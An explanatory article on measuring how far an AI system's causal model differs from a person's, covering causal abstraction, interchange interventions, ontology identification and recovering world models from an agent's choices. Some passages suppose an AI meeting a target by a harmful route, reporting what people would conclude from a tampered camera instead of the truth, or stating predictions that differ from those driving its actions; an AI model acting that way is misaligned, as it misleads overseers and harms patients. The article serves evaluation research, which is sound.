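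In a made-up example, a patient's percentage risk of heart disease is 10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.2 × HDL. The patient's total cholesterol is 230, and a doctor wants to lower it to 200.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 160 | 70 | 230 | 12% |
| After lowering LDL | 130 | 70 | 200 | 9% |
| After lowering HDL | 160 | 40 | 200 | 18% |

Setting total cholesterol to 200 has no definite effect in this model. It could cut the risk by a quarter or raise it by half, depending on how it is done. Spirtes and Scheines called such an action an ambiguous manipulation. Under a theorem by Rubenstein and colleagues, the total would be a legitimate variable in a linear model like this one if LDL and HDL had the same effect per unit.

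This ambiguity can cause harm when a person's model contains only total cholesterol and an AI system's model separates its parts. The person may ask the system to reduce the total, expecting the risk of heart disease to fall. The system could do so by lowering HDL, even though its own model would predict the harm. Comparing the two models' predictions for "total = 200" would not reveal the problem, because the system's model has no single prediction for that value. The evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by listing concrete actions, such as prescribing a particular drug, instead of target values.

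### Measuring an imperfect match

Few useful abstractions are exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of the ideal gas law, which describes real gases only approximately. They intervene and then translate, translate and then intervene, and measure the abstraction's error as the distance between the two results. The evaluator chooses a distance measure that reflects which variables matter. For probabilistic models, the error for one intervention is the average distance over background conditions, which the method pairs between the models to make that average as small as possible. For a yes-or-no outcome like heart disease, this error can be as low as the difference between the two predicted risks.

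Their basic measure is the largest error over all allowed detailed interventions. Suppose the person's model predicts a risk of 9 per cent at a total of 200, because the usual treatment lowers LDL. Its worst-case error is 9 percentage points, which occurs with treatments that lower HDL. A model that predicted 13.5 per cent would have a worst-case error of only 4.5 points, although its prediction would be wrong for both treatments.

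The worst case can be far-fetched, such as setting a room to 70°F by heating one corner to an extreme and freezing the rest until the average comes out right. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version that averages the errors over the ways of carrying out each coarse intervention, weighted by their probability, and then takes the largest of these averages. If 90 per cent of treatments lower LDL and 10 per cent lower HDL, the model that predicts 9 per cent has an average error of 0.9 points and the one that predicts 13.5 per cent has an average error of 4.5, which reverses their ranking.

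Those probabilities come from how people usually act. An AI system that searches for the cheapest or fastest way to reach a target may choose a method that people rarely use, so an average based on past practice could greatly understate the error. The worst-case error is the safer measure when the system chooses the method.

Small errors in a detailed model can also become large after translation. Beckers and colleagues show that the distance between two detailed states may be unrelated to the distance between their translations. If "high" begins at 140, a system that predicts 139 instead of 141 is off by only two units, but its prediction translates to "normal" instead of "high" in the doctor's model.

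### Variables that one model hides

An evaluator can also miss a disagreement about interventions on a variable that the comparison leaves out. Peyrard and West construct two models in which a hidden variable Z, normally distributed around 0, causes both X and Y. In one, X = λZ and Y = −λZ. In the other, the signs are reversed. The models have the same graph and the same joint distribution of X and Y, because the distribution of Z is symmetric around 0. But if someone sets Z to 1, the first model predicts X = λ and Y = −λ, while the second predicts the opposite. Their predictions for X then differ by 2λ, which has no upper limit as λ increases.

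If nobody can set Z, the disagreement has no practical effect, and Peyrard and West say their observational and interventional distances remain meaningful when calculated on the observed variables alone. This is less reassuring when comparing a person's model with an AI system's, because the system may be able to act on something that the person models as background noise.

Hidden common causes also affect comparisons of graphs. Structural intervention distance and its generalisations by Henckel and colleagues assume that there are none. Li and Kilbertus (2025), in *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents*, remove this assumption with the *fixing identification distance*. Their graphs use a double-headed arrow to show that two variables share a hidden cause. For each cause and outcome, the method works as follows:

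1. Derive every formula for the effect that each graph permits. This involves "fixing" variables one at a time, which removes the arrows into a variable and divides the joint distribution by that variable's probability given everything it doesn't influence. Different orders of fixing can give different formulas that are all valid.
2. Simplify the formulas to a standard form, so that two ways of writing the same expression count as one.
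3. Compare the two graphs' lists of formulas and measure how much they overlap.

Suppose the clinic never recorded blood pressure. One doctor draws an arrow from the drug to recovery, so her formula for the drug's effect is the raw recovery rate. Another draws the same arrow and adds a double-headed one, because he suspects that something unrecorded influences both. Under his graph, no formula can calculate the effect from the records. The distance detects this disagreement about whether the effect can be calculated, even though both doctors agree that the drug affects recovery. It allows for unrecorded variables, but both graphs must still have the same observed variables because it has no way to translate between different ones.

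### Swapping activations inside a neural network

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use abstraction maps as an experimental test. A network is a causal model whose variables are the activations of its neurons, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the definition of constructive abstraction to neural networks, with the network as the detailed model and a simple algorithm as the coarse one.

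The test uses *interchange interventions*, which copy activations from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the activations that supposedly represent one of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run it on a base input, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Give the variable the value it has for the source input, and leave the rest of the base input as it was.
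4. Check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs that pass. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. If the base input is two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning one, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. If the evaluator then replaces the first variable's value with its value from an input whose first pair doesn't match, the answer should become yes.

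Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also represent other things. Researchers who tested a network trained on this task found no separate groups of neurons that behaved like the two variables. They did find separate parts that behaved this way after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations with different axes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the resulting swap, which rotates both sets of activations, exchanges the relevant part, and rotates back before the network continues. Distributed alignment search trains the rotation to make as many swaps as possible succeed. Developers can also train the network itself so that the swaps succeed, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does.

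Intervening on a network's activations is different from intervening in the world. Suppose a network reads a patient's blood pressure and treatment and predicts the chance of recovery. If we run it on a treated patient with normal blood pressure and swap in its representation of high blood pressure, the prediction should fall from 0.90 to 0.30. That would show that the network uses blood pressure to predict recovery, but not whether it fits H or A, because both models predict the same recovery rates given the drug and the blood pressure. They differ on whether giving the drug changes blood pressure, which this network never has to predict.

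The arrows in the two settings can point in opposite directions. For example, a network that diagnoses a disease from a fever computes the disease from the symptom, although in the world the disease causes the fever. An evaluator has to examine a system's predictions about actions directly, which requires other methods of recovering its causal model.

### Maps that are flexible enough to fit anything

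Searching for the best-matching map is risky even in the clinic example. When the evaluator matches the drug in A with the drug in H, the predicted recovery rates differ by 0.18 under both treatments. If the evaluator instead matches A's "no drug" with H's "drug", and A's "drug" with H's "no drug", they differ by only 0.08. Under this better-fitting map, the same treatment also appears to be best in both models, although a doctor using one model would give the drug and a doctor using the other would withhold it.

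Tests on neural networks rule out this trick by fixing the meaning of the inputs and outputs, but they leave the map for the layers in between open. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it, given a few other assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
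- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Each layer has some activations that would produce any given output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit.

The second and third assumptions suggest why. If activations always identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can use them to work out what the algorithm would compute for that input. If every output is reachable, the map can then supply activations that produce the algorithm's answer, so the network can pass the test even though the map did the computation.

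Sutter and colleagues confirmed experimentally that this happens even when a network can't perform the task. They gave Pythia language models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only internal variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time in untrained networks with random weights. With maps restricted to rotations, accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did.

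One reply is therefore to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This assumes that networks store information linearly, which is often a good approximation. But Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store it non-linearly. When these networks memorise a sequence of symbols, the direction of the activations represents each symbol, and their order of magnitude represents its position. Allowing only linear maps could miss a variable that the network uses.

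Geiger and colleagues accept that even an elaborate map gives some control over a network, and so satisfies a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm. But they prefer to judge a map by whether it also predicts what the network will do with new inputs. If we explain a child's success at the matching task with faces by saying that the child compares the two pairs, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. The flexible maps can fail such a test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

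Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, made a language model appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman, which no competent model of English does. The model's activations contain one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that makes a plural verb more likely. A linear map can link the two directions, so that swapping gender also pushes the verb towards the plural.

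The same paper describes a more plausible case, in which Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, adds two-digit numbers. The hypothesis was that the model has a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation did well on this kind of test. Yet when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still added correctly 98.8 per cent of the time, down from 99.1 per cent. The model apparently relied little on those dimensions, though networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Plain rotations did not reliably produce these false matches in the experiments, but the paper proves that they could under stricter conditions.

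### Ontology identification

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can satisfy the definition for the same pair of models. An evaluator who compares a person's model with an AI system's model therefore needs the map that picks out what the person means. AI alignment researchers call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world.

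The Alignment Research Center set out the problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting truthful answers from an AI system about things that people can't check. In its main example, a system guards a diamond in a vault and a person watches through a camera. The person wants to translate the system's internal state into an answer to the question "Is the diamond still there?" One possible translation reports whether the diamond is there according to the system's model. Another predicts what the person would conclude from the camera image. As long as nobody tampers with the camera, the two give the same answers, so training on answers that people have judged correct could produce either.

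The clinic example has the same problem. Suppose the system's model contains both a patient's actual blood pressure and the reading on the nurse's monitor. One map translates the actual pressure into H's variable Z, and the other translates the reading into Z. If the monitor is accurate, both maps fit all the records perfectly. Suppose a fault then makes the monitor show "high" for an untreated patient whose pressure is normal. The system still predicts an 80 per cent chance of recovery. Under the first map, H predicts the same. The second map sets Z to high, so H predicts 20 per cent, an error of 60 percentage points.

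Requiring that translating and intervening give the same result in either order helps with ontology identification, because it rules out maps that fit only while the sensors work. But the evaluator must be able to set the monitor's reading in the system's model without changing the patient's pressure, which requires already knowing where the system represents at least one of them. The person's own variable must also be definite enough to have a right translation, and many everyday concepts aren't. Even so, an evaluator should include monitor faults among the interventions to test. No doctor would choose to cause one, but without them the evaluator can't tell from the records whether the map has matched the patient's pressure or the monitor's reading.

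## Recovering an AI system's causal model

To calculate a distance, the evaluator has to match variables and also recover the part of the system's model that the chosen measure uses. Structural Hamming distance and structural intervention distance use the graph, total variation distance (TV) and interventional KL divergence use the predicted outcomes of interventions, and regret uses only the system's choices. The evaluator can recover these parts by examining a network's activations, inferring them from the system's choices, or asking the system for them.

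### Inferring a model from choices

A doctor's choices about the clinic's drug, even at every possible treatment cost, reveal only the size of the benefit the doctor expects. Choices reveal much more if the evaluator can watch an agent adapt to changes in its environment, as *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves. The theorem concerns a decision task with three parts:

- a set of variables that describe the environment, with an unknown causal graph and no common causes left out
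- a decision, which the agent bases on whichever of these variables it can see
- a utility function, known to the evaluator, that depends on the decision and on some of the variables

The evaluator then changes the environment. Each change, or shift, applies a fixed rule to one or more variables, such as setting a variable to a constant or flipping it from 0 to 1. The evaluator can also mix two shifts, so that one happens with probability q and the other with probability 1−q. The agent knows which shift has happened but gets no chance to practise. The theorem assumes that after every such shift, the agent's regret is at most a small amount δ.

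The best choice must also depend on the environment's probabilities, and the decision must not change any variable that determines the utility. The doctor's choice of treatment breaks this last condition because the drug affects recovery, so the example below uses a decision that does not affect patients' health.

### A worked switching point

A ward manager decides whether to reserve a hospital bed for each patient. A reserved bed is worth 9 units if the patient doesn't recover and wastes 1 unit if the patient does. Reserving is worthwhile when the patient's chance of not recovering is above 10 per cent, because at 10 per cent the expected gain equals the expected waste (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1).

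An evaluator can find out what the manager expects the drug to do without asking for any probabilities:

1. Tell the manager that everyone on the ward has been given the drug, and note the decision. A manager who uses H reserves beds.
2. Find a situation where the opposite decision is clearly right, such as a ward where every patient recovers.
3. Describe a mixed ward, where a share q of the patients come from the first group and the rest from the second, and the manager can't tell them apart.
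4. Vary q until the manager's decision switches.

At the switching point, q times the expected rate of non-recovery equals 0.10. If the manager switches at q = 0.25, they expect 40 per cent of treated patients not to recover, as H predicts.

| Manager's model | Expected recovery with the drug | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| A | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.56 |

In general, let Δ be the advantage in expected utility of one decision over the other in the situation of interest, and Δ′ its advantage in the opposite situation. The switching point is then

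q = 1 / (1 − Δ/Δ′)

For a manager who uses H, reserving has an advantage of 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1 = 3 when everyone takes the drug and −1 when everyone recovers, so q = 1/4.

The evaluator recovers the rest of the model by working backwards from the utility. Fixing both the drug and the blood pressure in each of their four combinations gives the recovery rate for each group of patients. The evaluator then fixes only the drug. Given the group rates that H and A share, an overall recovery rate of 0.60 with the drug means that half the patients have high blood pressure, while 0.42 means that 80 per cent do. If the share with high blood pressure changes when the evaluator withholds the drug, the manager's model has an arrow from the drug to blood pressure. Fixing only blood pressure shows in the same way how doctors prescribe in the manager's model.

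For almost all decision tasks, an agent that chooses optimally after every shift reveals the graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility, directly or indirectly. The exceptions require a precise coincidence. For example, a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average never affects the choices of an agent that maximises the average.

### When the agent makes mistakes

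Real agents don't switch at exactly the right point. If the manager's regret can be as high as 0.1 units, a manager who uses H could switch anywhere between 0.225 and 0.275, and the evaluator would estimate a recovery rate between 0.56 and 0.64. The evaluator could still rule out A, because a manager who uses A would switch between 0.155 and 0.190. With a regret of up to 0.3 units, the ranges overlap, and a switch at 0.20 could come from either model.

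*Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. The method may miss arrows whose effects are too weak to distinguish from the error, but it doesn't add false ones. A simulation used 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. When the permitted regret was 30 per cent of the difference in utility between the two decisions, the method still found the correct graph about 90 per cent of the time. The baseline picked one of two possible arrows at random.

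The proof also works if the evaluator calculates regret with a person's model, H, instead of the real world. If a system's choices have low regret under H after every shift, the model recovered from those choices must be close to H. A and B can each match H on a particular decision, but neither could do so after every shift. If a system and a person agree on the same decision across all shifts, that is therefore close to proof that they share a model.

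### Agents that pursue many goals

The theorem about shifts doesn't cover agents whose actions change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for such agents in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe, and fixed probabilities of moving between states after each action. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other.

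The agent receives goals made of subgoals, each of which it has to achieve now, in the next step or eventually. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance.

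The extraction algorithm uses goals with two incompatible alternatives. Suppose a system treats a series of new patients without knowing their blood pressure, and an evaluator wants to know how often it expects the drug to work:

1. Give the system a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can begin with action a and then treat ten patients, of whom at most k recover. Or it can begin with action b and then treat ten patients, of whom more than k recover.
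2. Record the system's first action, which shows which alternative it is pursuing.
3. Raise k until the system switches from b to a.
4. Estimate the recovery rate as (k − ½)/10.

Under H, the chance that at most five of ten treated patients recover is 37 per cent, and the chance that at most six recover is 62 per cent. The best choice therefore switches at k = 6, which gives an estimate of 0.55. With 100 patients it switches at 60, and the estimate is 0.595.

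An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pursue an alternative that is only half as likely to succeed as the other. With ten patients, it could switch at five, six or seven, so the estimate could be anything from 0.45 to 0.65. In general, if p is the true probability and n the maximum depth of the goals, the error is at most

√(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

The table shows this limit for p = 0.6. Treating m patients corresponds to a depth of 2m+1.

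| Patients | Goal depth | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.155 | 0.219 | 0.490 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

Even an agent that fails 90% of the time must have accurate information about its environment if it maintains that rate on very deep goals. Rare events are an exception. If the drug kills one patient in 1,000, the limit on the error at depth 201 is about 0.003 even for a perfect agent, which is three times the probability of death. The agent could therefore be excellent at these goals without having learned that the drug can kill.

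### Why short-sighted agents escape the theorem

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model in this sense. It needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices place no limits on the environment's probabilities. Any choices it makes would also be optimal in an environment where every action has the same effects, and where the probability of any given result could be anything from 0 to 1.

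Multi-step goals reveal more because the agent has to compare "at most k recoveries" with "more than k", and the answer depends on how large the probability is. The mixed ward works similarly because the manager has to weigh the drug's effects against a known alternative.

### Which causal relations stay hidden

The recovered probabilities describe what follows each action, so they can separate H from A if giving the drug is one of the system's actions. They don't show how variables within the same state affect each other. Like the rival to A in the discussion of interventional KL, a rival to H in which the drug affects recovery, and the drug and recovery both affect blood pressure, could match all of H's predictions about giving or withholding the drug. But if somebody gave a patient the drug and set their blood pressure to normal, H would predict a 90 per cent chance of recovery and the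 rival 60 per cent.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals. This gap matters more when a person will rely on the system's model to choose an action the system can't take, such as lowering blood pressure directly, than when an evaluator only wants to predict the results of actions the system can take.

The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the algorithm recovers a model of that environment. A system that believed A in a world where H is true might fail too often for the theorem to apply. But the same proof works if the agent's choices are nearly the best *by its own model*, and the algorithm then recovers that model. An evaluator who wants to know what a system believes needs this second version, which assumes that the system has a model and acts on it.

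### Random choices and hidden states

Many AI systems choose partly at random, and few see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. That limit makes sense because an agent that knew nothing about the environment could succeed at least half as often as the best agent by tossing a coin between the two alternatives. The guarantee also becomes weaker. With 100 patients, a true recovery rate of 0.6 and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound on the error rises from about 0.055 to 0.085.

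Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals an agent must be good at. The number of goals of a given depth grows doubly exponentially with depth, but goals that combine just two sequences are enough, and their number grows only exponentially.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on *average* regret, and considers agents that see only part of the environment. The evaluator can look for such an agent's *predictive state*, the probabilities it gives to future observations after a specified sequence of actions. The evaluator can't infer the probability of moving between hidden states from the agent's choices, because different hidden processes can produce the same behaviour.

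Simple bets don't reveal these probabilities. At even odds, a system will bet on a treated patient's recovery whether it uses H or B, since both put the chance of recovery above 50 per cent. Nayebi instead lets the system choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this with different chances. Suppose the lotteries have winning chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A system that uses H prefers to bet on recovery in six of the ten cases, which gives an estimate of 0.6. A system that uses A does so in four cases, and one that uses B in eight.

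The estimate is sensitive to mistakes. With K lotteries and average regret δ, the average squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 2 per cent raises that limit to 0.21, which is more than the difference between H and A.

Nayebi also proves that an agent with low regret must remember whatever changes the right bet. Suppose two patients have the same reading today, but one has just taken a tablet that will soon wear off. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must place the same bet on both, so it will lose more often than necessary if the right bets clearly differ.

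For matching two models' variables, this means that if two agents have almost no regret on the same bets, and neither remembers more than those bets require, their memory states correspond one to one. The correspondence covers only distinctions that change a fairly confident bet. H and B could pass the same set of even-odds bets and still give different probabilities, and an agent need not make distinctions that the tests don't cover.

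### What behaviour in one environment cannot reveal

These theorems all require the evaluator to watch an agent respond to many shifts, goals or bets. In practice, an evaluator may have only records of how a system behaved in one environment and want to know what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much the evaluator can infer from those records. They assume that the system maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the original environment.

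In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and an unrecorded factor affects both. Two models of this situation predict exactly the same blood pressures and outcomes for each treatment, but they predict different outcomes when a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value, Z = 1.

| Chance of a good outcome with blood pressure fixed at Z = 1 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
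|---|---|---|
| One possible model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Another possible model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system using the first model would choose treatment 1, and a system using the second would choose treatment 0. The records can't show which model the system has, because only 40 per cent of patients naturally had Z = 1. They show what the system expects for those patients, but not what it expects would happen if somebody changed the blood pressure of the other 60 per cent.

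The records become more useful when the new situation was already common. Suppose a system knows the drug's effects as H describes them, and everyone's blood pressure is about to be set to normal. If a share s of patients already had normal pressure, the recovery rate with the drug is at least 0.9s, the rate if none of the other patients would recover. Without the drug it is at most 0.8s + (1−s), the rate if all of them would. The evaluator can be sure that the system will give the drug only if 0.9s is larger than 0.8s + (1−s). That requires s to be above about 91 per cent, and in the clinic it is 50 per cent.

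Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that blood pressure works differently in a new hospital, but not how, an evaluator can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision it might make there. The evaluator can narrow the possibilities by observing the system in several environments or learning which variables have no hidden common causes.

Some of a system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. For example, one definition calls a decision fair to a person if the outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with a system that believes its decisions are fair in this sense, so behaviour alone can never show that a system knows it is being unfair. Whether a decision is fair in this sense is a counterfactual question, which belongs to the third level of Pearl's hierarchy. Nayebi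 shows that even perfect knowledge of what follows each action generally does not settle such questions.

### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

The strongest results assume that the agent has low regret after every shift, including shifts no real agent would face, such as a ward where somebody has set each patient's recovery from outside. A system might handle ordinary changes well and fail on strange ones. *Robust agents learn causal world models* acknowledges that this assumption is demanding, and predicts that agents which adapt to fewer shifts would still reveal part of their causal knowledge.

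There is some evidence that the methods work even when agents fail at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. But they were accurate on average, and improved as the agents gained experience.

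| Agent's training | Average error, goal depth 10 | Average error, goal depth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.111 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.031 |

These agents were favourable cases, though, because each one learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent consistently acts on one, but not that it would work for a large neural network in a complicated environment. A system that knows a lot but plans badly could also appear to know less than it does.

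To use these methods, the evaluator also needs to know what the agent wants. A manager who uses H and values a needed bed at 9 units switches at q = 0.25. A manager who uses A and values a needed bed at about 5.9 units switches at the same point. That manager reserves a bed when the chance of non-recovery is above 14.5 per cent, and under A the chance at q = 0.25 is 0.25 × 0.58 = 0.145. Bellot and colleagues consider systems that pursue a stand-in for the intended goal, and conclude that an evaluator can learn nothing about a new environment from such a system's choices without assuming some relation between the two goals. In the ward, the evaluator could first state exactly what share of patients will recover and see where the manager switches. This would show how the manager values beds before any question about the drug comes up, but the evaluator could rely on those values in later tests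 only if they stayed the same.

### Asking the system

An evaluator can question a language model directly instead of offering it bets. To recover the graph, the evaluator can ask, for each ordered pair of variables, whether changing the first would change the second if everything else stayed fixed. That takes six questions for the clinic's three variables and 380 for 20 variables. To get the probabilities, the evaluator can ask how many of 1,000 patients would recover if all of them received the drug.

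The question has to specify an intervention, such as giving everyone the drug. The answer to "How many of the patients who take the drug recover?" is the observational rate, which is 42 per cent in both H and A. A system that gives the same answer to the interventional and observational questions may have Model A, or may have missed the difference between them. To find out which, the evaluator can ask what share of patients would have high blood pressure if everyone took the drug. The answer should be 50 per cent under H and 80 per cent under A.

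Questions like this also test whether a system's answers are consistent. Suppose it gives recovery rates of 90 and 30 per cent for treated patients with normal and high blood pressure, and expects half of all treated patients to have high blood pressure. To be consistent, it must predict an overall recovery rate of 60 per cent. If it gives another figure, no single causal model can produce all its answers, and a distance calculated from them would depend on which answers the evaluator used. Answers about arrows can clash too. A system may reply that the drug affects blood pressure and that blood pressure affects who gets the drug. Both can be true at different times, so the evaluator has to treat blood pressure before and after treatment as separate variables, or the graph will contain a cycle.

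A system should give the same answer to equivalent wordings of a question, and the spread in its answers limits how small a difference the evaluator can detect. If its prediction for the drug varied from 0.50 to 0.70 across paraphrases, a TV of 0.10 from the doctor's model could be due to the phrasing. The evaluator should ask each question in several ways and report the range of distances.

Even consistent answers may not describe what drives the system's actions. A language model could repeat what medical texts say about a drug and still choose treatments on a different basis. *Robust agents learn causal world models* notes that large models had scored highly on causal reasoning tests by 2023, but that researchers disagreed about whether this was real causal reasoning. Training on answers that people judge correct doesn't guarantee that a system's answers reflect its own causal model, because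 it could produce a system that predicts what people would conclude, as with the diamond in the vault.

A system's choices can be used to check its stated predictions. Suppose a system states that 60 per cent of treated patients would recover, but reserves beds as if only 42 per cent would, switching at q = 0.17 instead of 0.25. If the evaluator has correctly measured how the system values beds, the system's statement and actions reflect different expectations. The expectations behind its actions matter more to a hospital that lets it manage the ward. The test should let the system make actual reservations, at least in a simulation, because its reply to "Would you reserve a bed?" is only another statement.

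Questions are still useful because they take little effort and can cover far more interventions than an evaluator could test through the system's choices. The evaluator could ask about all of them, then use choices to check a random sample of the answers and those where a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

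## Recovering a person's causal model, and whether it is the right standard

Comparing an AI system's model with a person's requires recovering the person's model too. Psychologists and management researchers do this by asking people to draw their causal beliefs, predict the results of hypothetical interventions, or make choices that depend on what causes what.

### Drawing causal beliefs

*Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps* (Langfield-Smith and Wirth, 1992) describes a causal map as a network of one person's beliefs about a topic at one time, with arrows showing causal links. It proposes measures for comparing two people's maps, or one person's maps at different times.

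Causal maps can be compared only if they use the same terms. In *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*, Markóczy and Goldberg (1995) have everyone work from one pool of concepts. *Comparative Cause Mapping of Organizational Cognitions* instead lets managers talk in their own words, and a researcher then translates the interviews into standard concepts. This keeps more of each manager's thinking but makes the comparison depend on the researcher's translation.

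The method used to elicit a causal map also affects the map. In *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown compared freehand drawing with questions about every pair of variables. The questions produced more elaborate maps, but participants found them harder to answer and thought the maps represented their views less well. If an evaluator questions a language model pair by pair but lets a doctor draw freehand, some of the extra arrows in the model's graph may come from the difference in method.

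### The distance ratio

Management researchers often compare maps using the *distance ratio*, which Langfield-Smith and Wirth developed and Markóczy and Goldberg refined. Write each map as a grid with a row and a column for every variable in either map. An entry is 1 if the row's variable raises the column's, −1 if it lowers it, and 0 if there is no arrow. The ratio is the total difference between the two grids divided by the largest total possible. Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009), in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system*, give a general formula with settings for the strength of links and other details. If all links have equal strength and no variable affects itself directly, it simplifies to

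distance ratio = Σ |uᵢⱼ − vᵢⱼ| / (m(m−1) + n(n−1))

where u and v are the entries in the two grids, and m and n are the numbers of variables in the two maps.

In Model H, high blood pressure makes treatment more likely (+1) and recovery less likely (−1), and the drug makes recovery more likely (+1). Model A reverses the arrow from blood pressure to treatment, so the grids differ by 1 in two places and the ratio is 2/(6+6), or 0.17. Model B has the same arrows and signs as Model H, so its ratio is 0.

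For maps with the same variables and no conflicting signs, the numerator equals the version of structural Hamming distance (SHD) that counts a reversed arrow twice. The ratio also counts some errors that SHD does not. A doctor who drew H's arrows but thought the drug was harmful would have an SHD of 0 from H but a distance ratio of 0.17, because 1 and −1 differ by 2.

Low ratios can be misleading when maps have few arrows. Schaffernicht and Groesser compare two textbook models of a growing company. One has 8 variables and 11 arrows, the other has 13 variables and 17 arrows, and they share only three arrows. That leaves 8 + 14 = 22 differences out of a possible 56 + 156 = 212, a ratio of 0.10. (They print a denominator of 203, which gives 0.108.) They take the low ratio as a sign of great similarity, but it would have been only 28/212, or 0.13, if the models had shared no arrows at all. The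 other common method compares only the arrows and supports the opposite conclusion, since the shared arrows make up 27 per cent of one model and 18 per cent of the other.

Differences in detail have the opposite effect and make people who agree look far apart. Suppose one doctor draws a positive arrow from the drug to recovery, and another draws a negative arrow from the drug to inflammation and a negative arrow from inflammation to recovery. They could agree completely about what the drug does for patients, but their distance ratio is 3/8, more than twice the ratio between H and A. *Mental model comparison* notes that current methods fail to account for such intermediate variables. *Making Mental Models of Dynamic Systems Comparable* proposes replacing the path between two chosen variables with a single arrow that combines the signs along it. Here the two negative signs combine into a positive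 one, so the doctors' maps match.

### Asking people to predict interventions

An evaluator can't calculate total variation distance (TV) or regret from a map without probabilities. To get the probabilities, the evaluator can ask the person how often an outcome would follow an intervention. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) tested whether people answer such questions differently from questions about observations.

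In one experiment, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Some learned that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, and the others learned that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. The two causal graphs are Markov equivalent, and all the students saw the same records of 20 animals. They then estimated how many of 20 new animals would have high xanthan.

| Situation | Common cause: correct | Common cause: average answer | Chain: correct | Chain: average answer |
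|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor observes high sonin | 16 | 14.8 | 16 | 13.7 |
| A doctor observes normal sonin | 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| A doctor raises sonin | 10 | 9.0 | 16 | 14.0 |
| A doctor lowers sonin | 10 | 6.3 | 4 | 3.1 |

The students gave similar answers about observations whichever graph they had, but different answers about interventions, although none had seen an intervention. This distinction separates H from A. Their largest error was about lowering sonin in the common-cause version. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that students struggled to imagine lowering a level that was already normal, so the error may come from the question more than from the students' causal beliefs.

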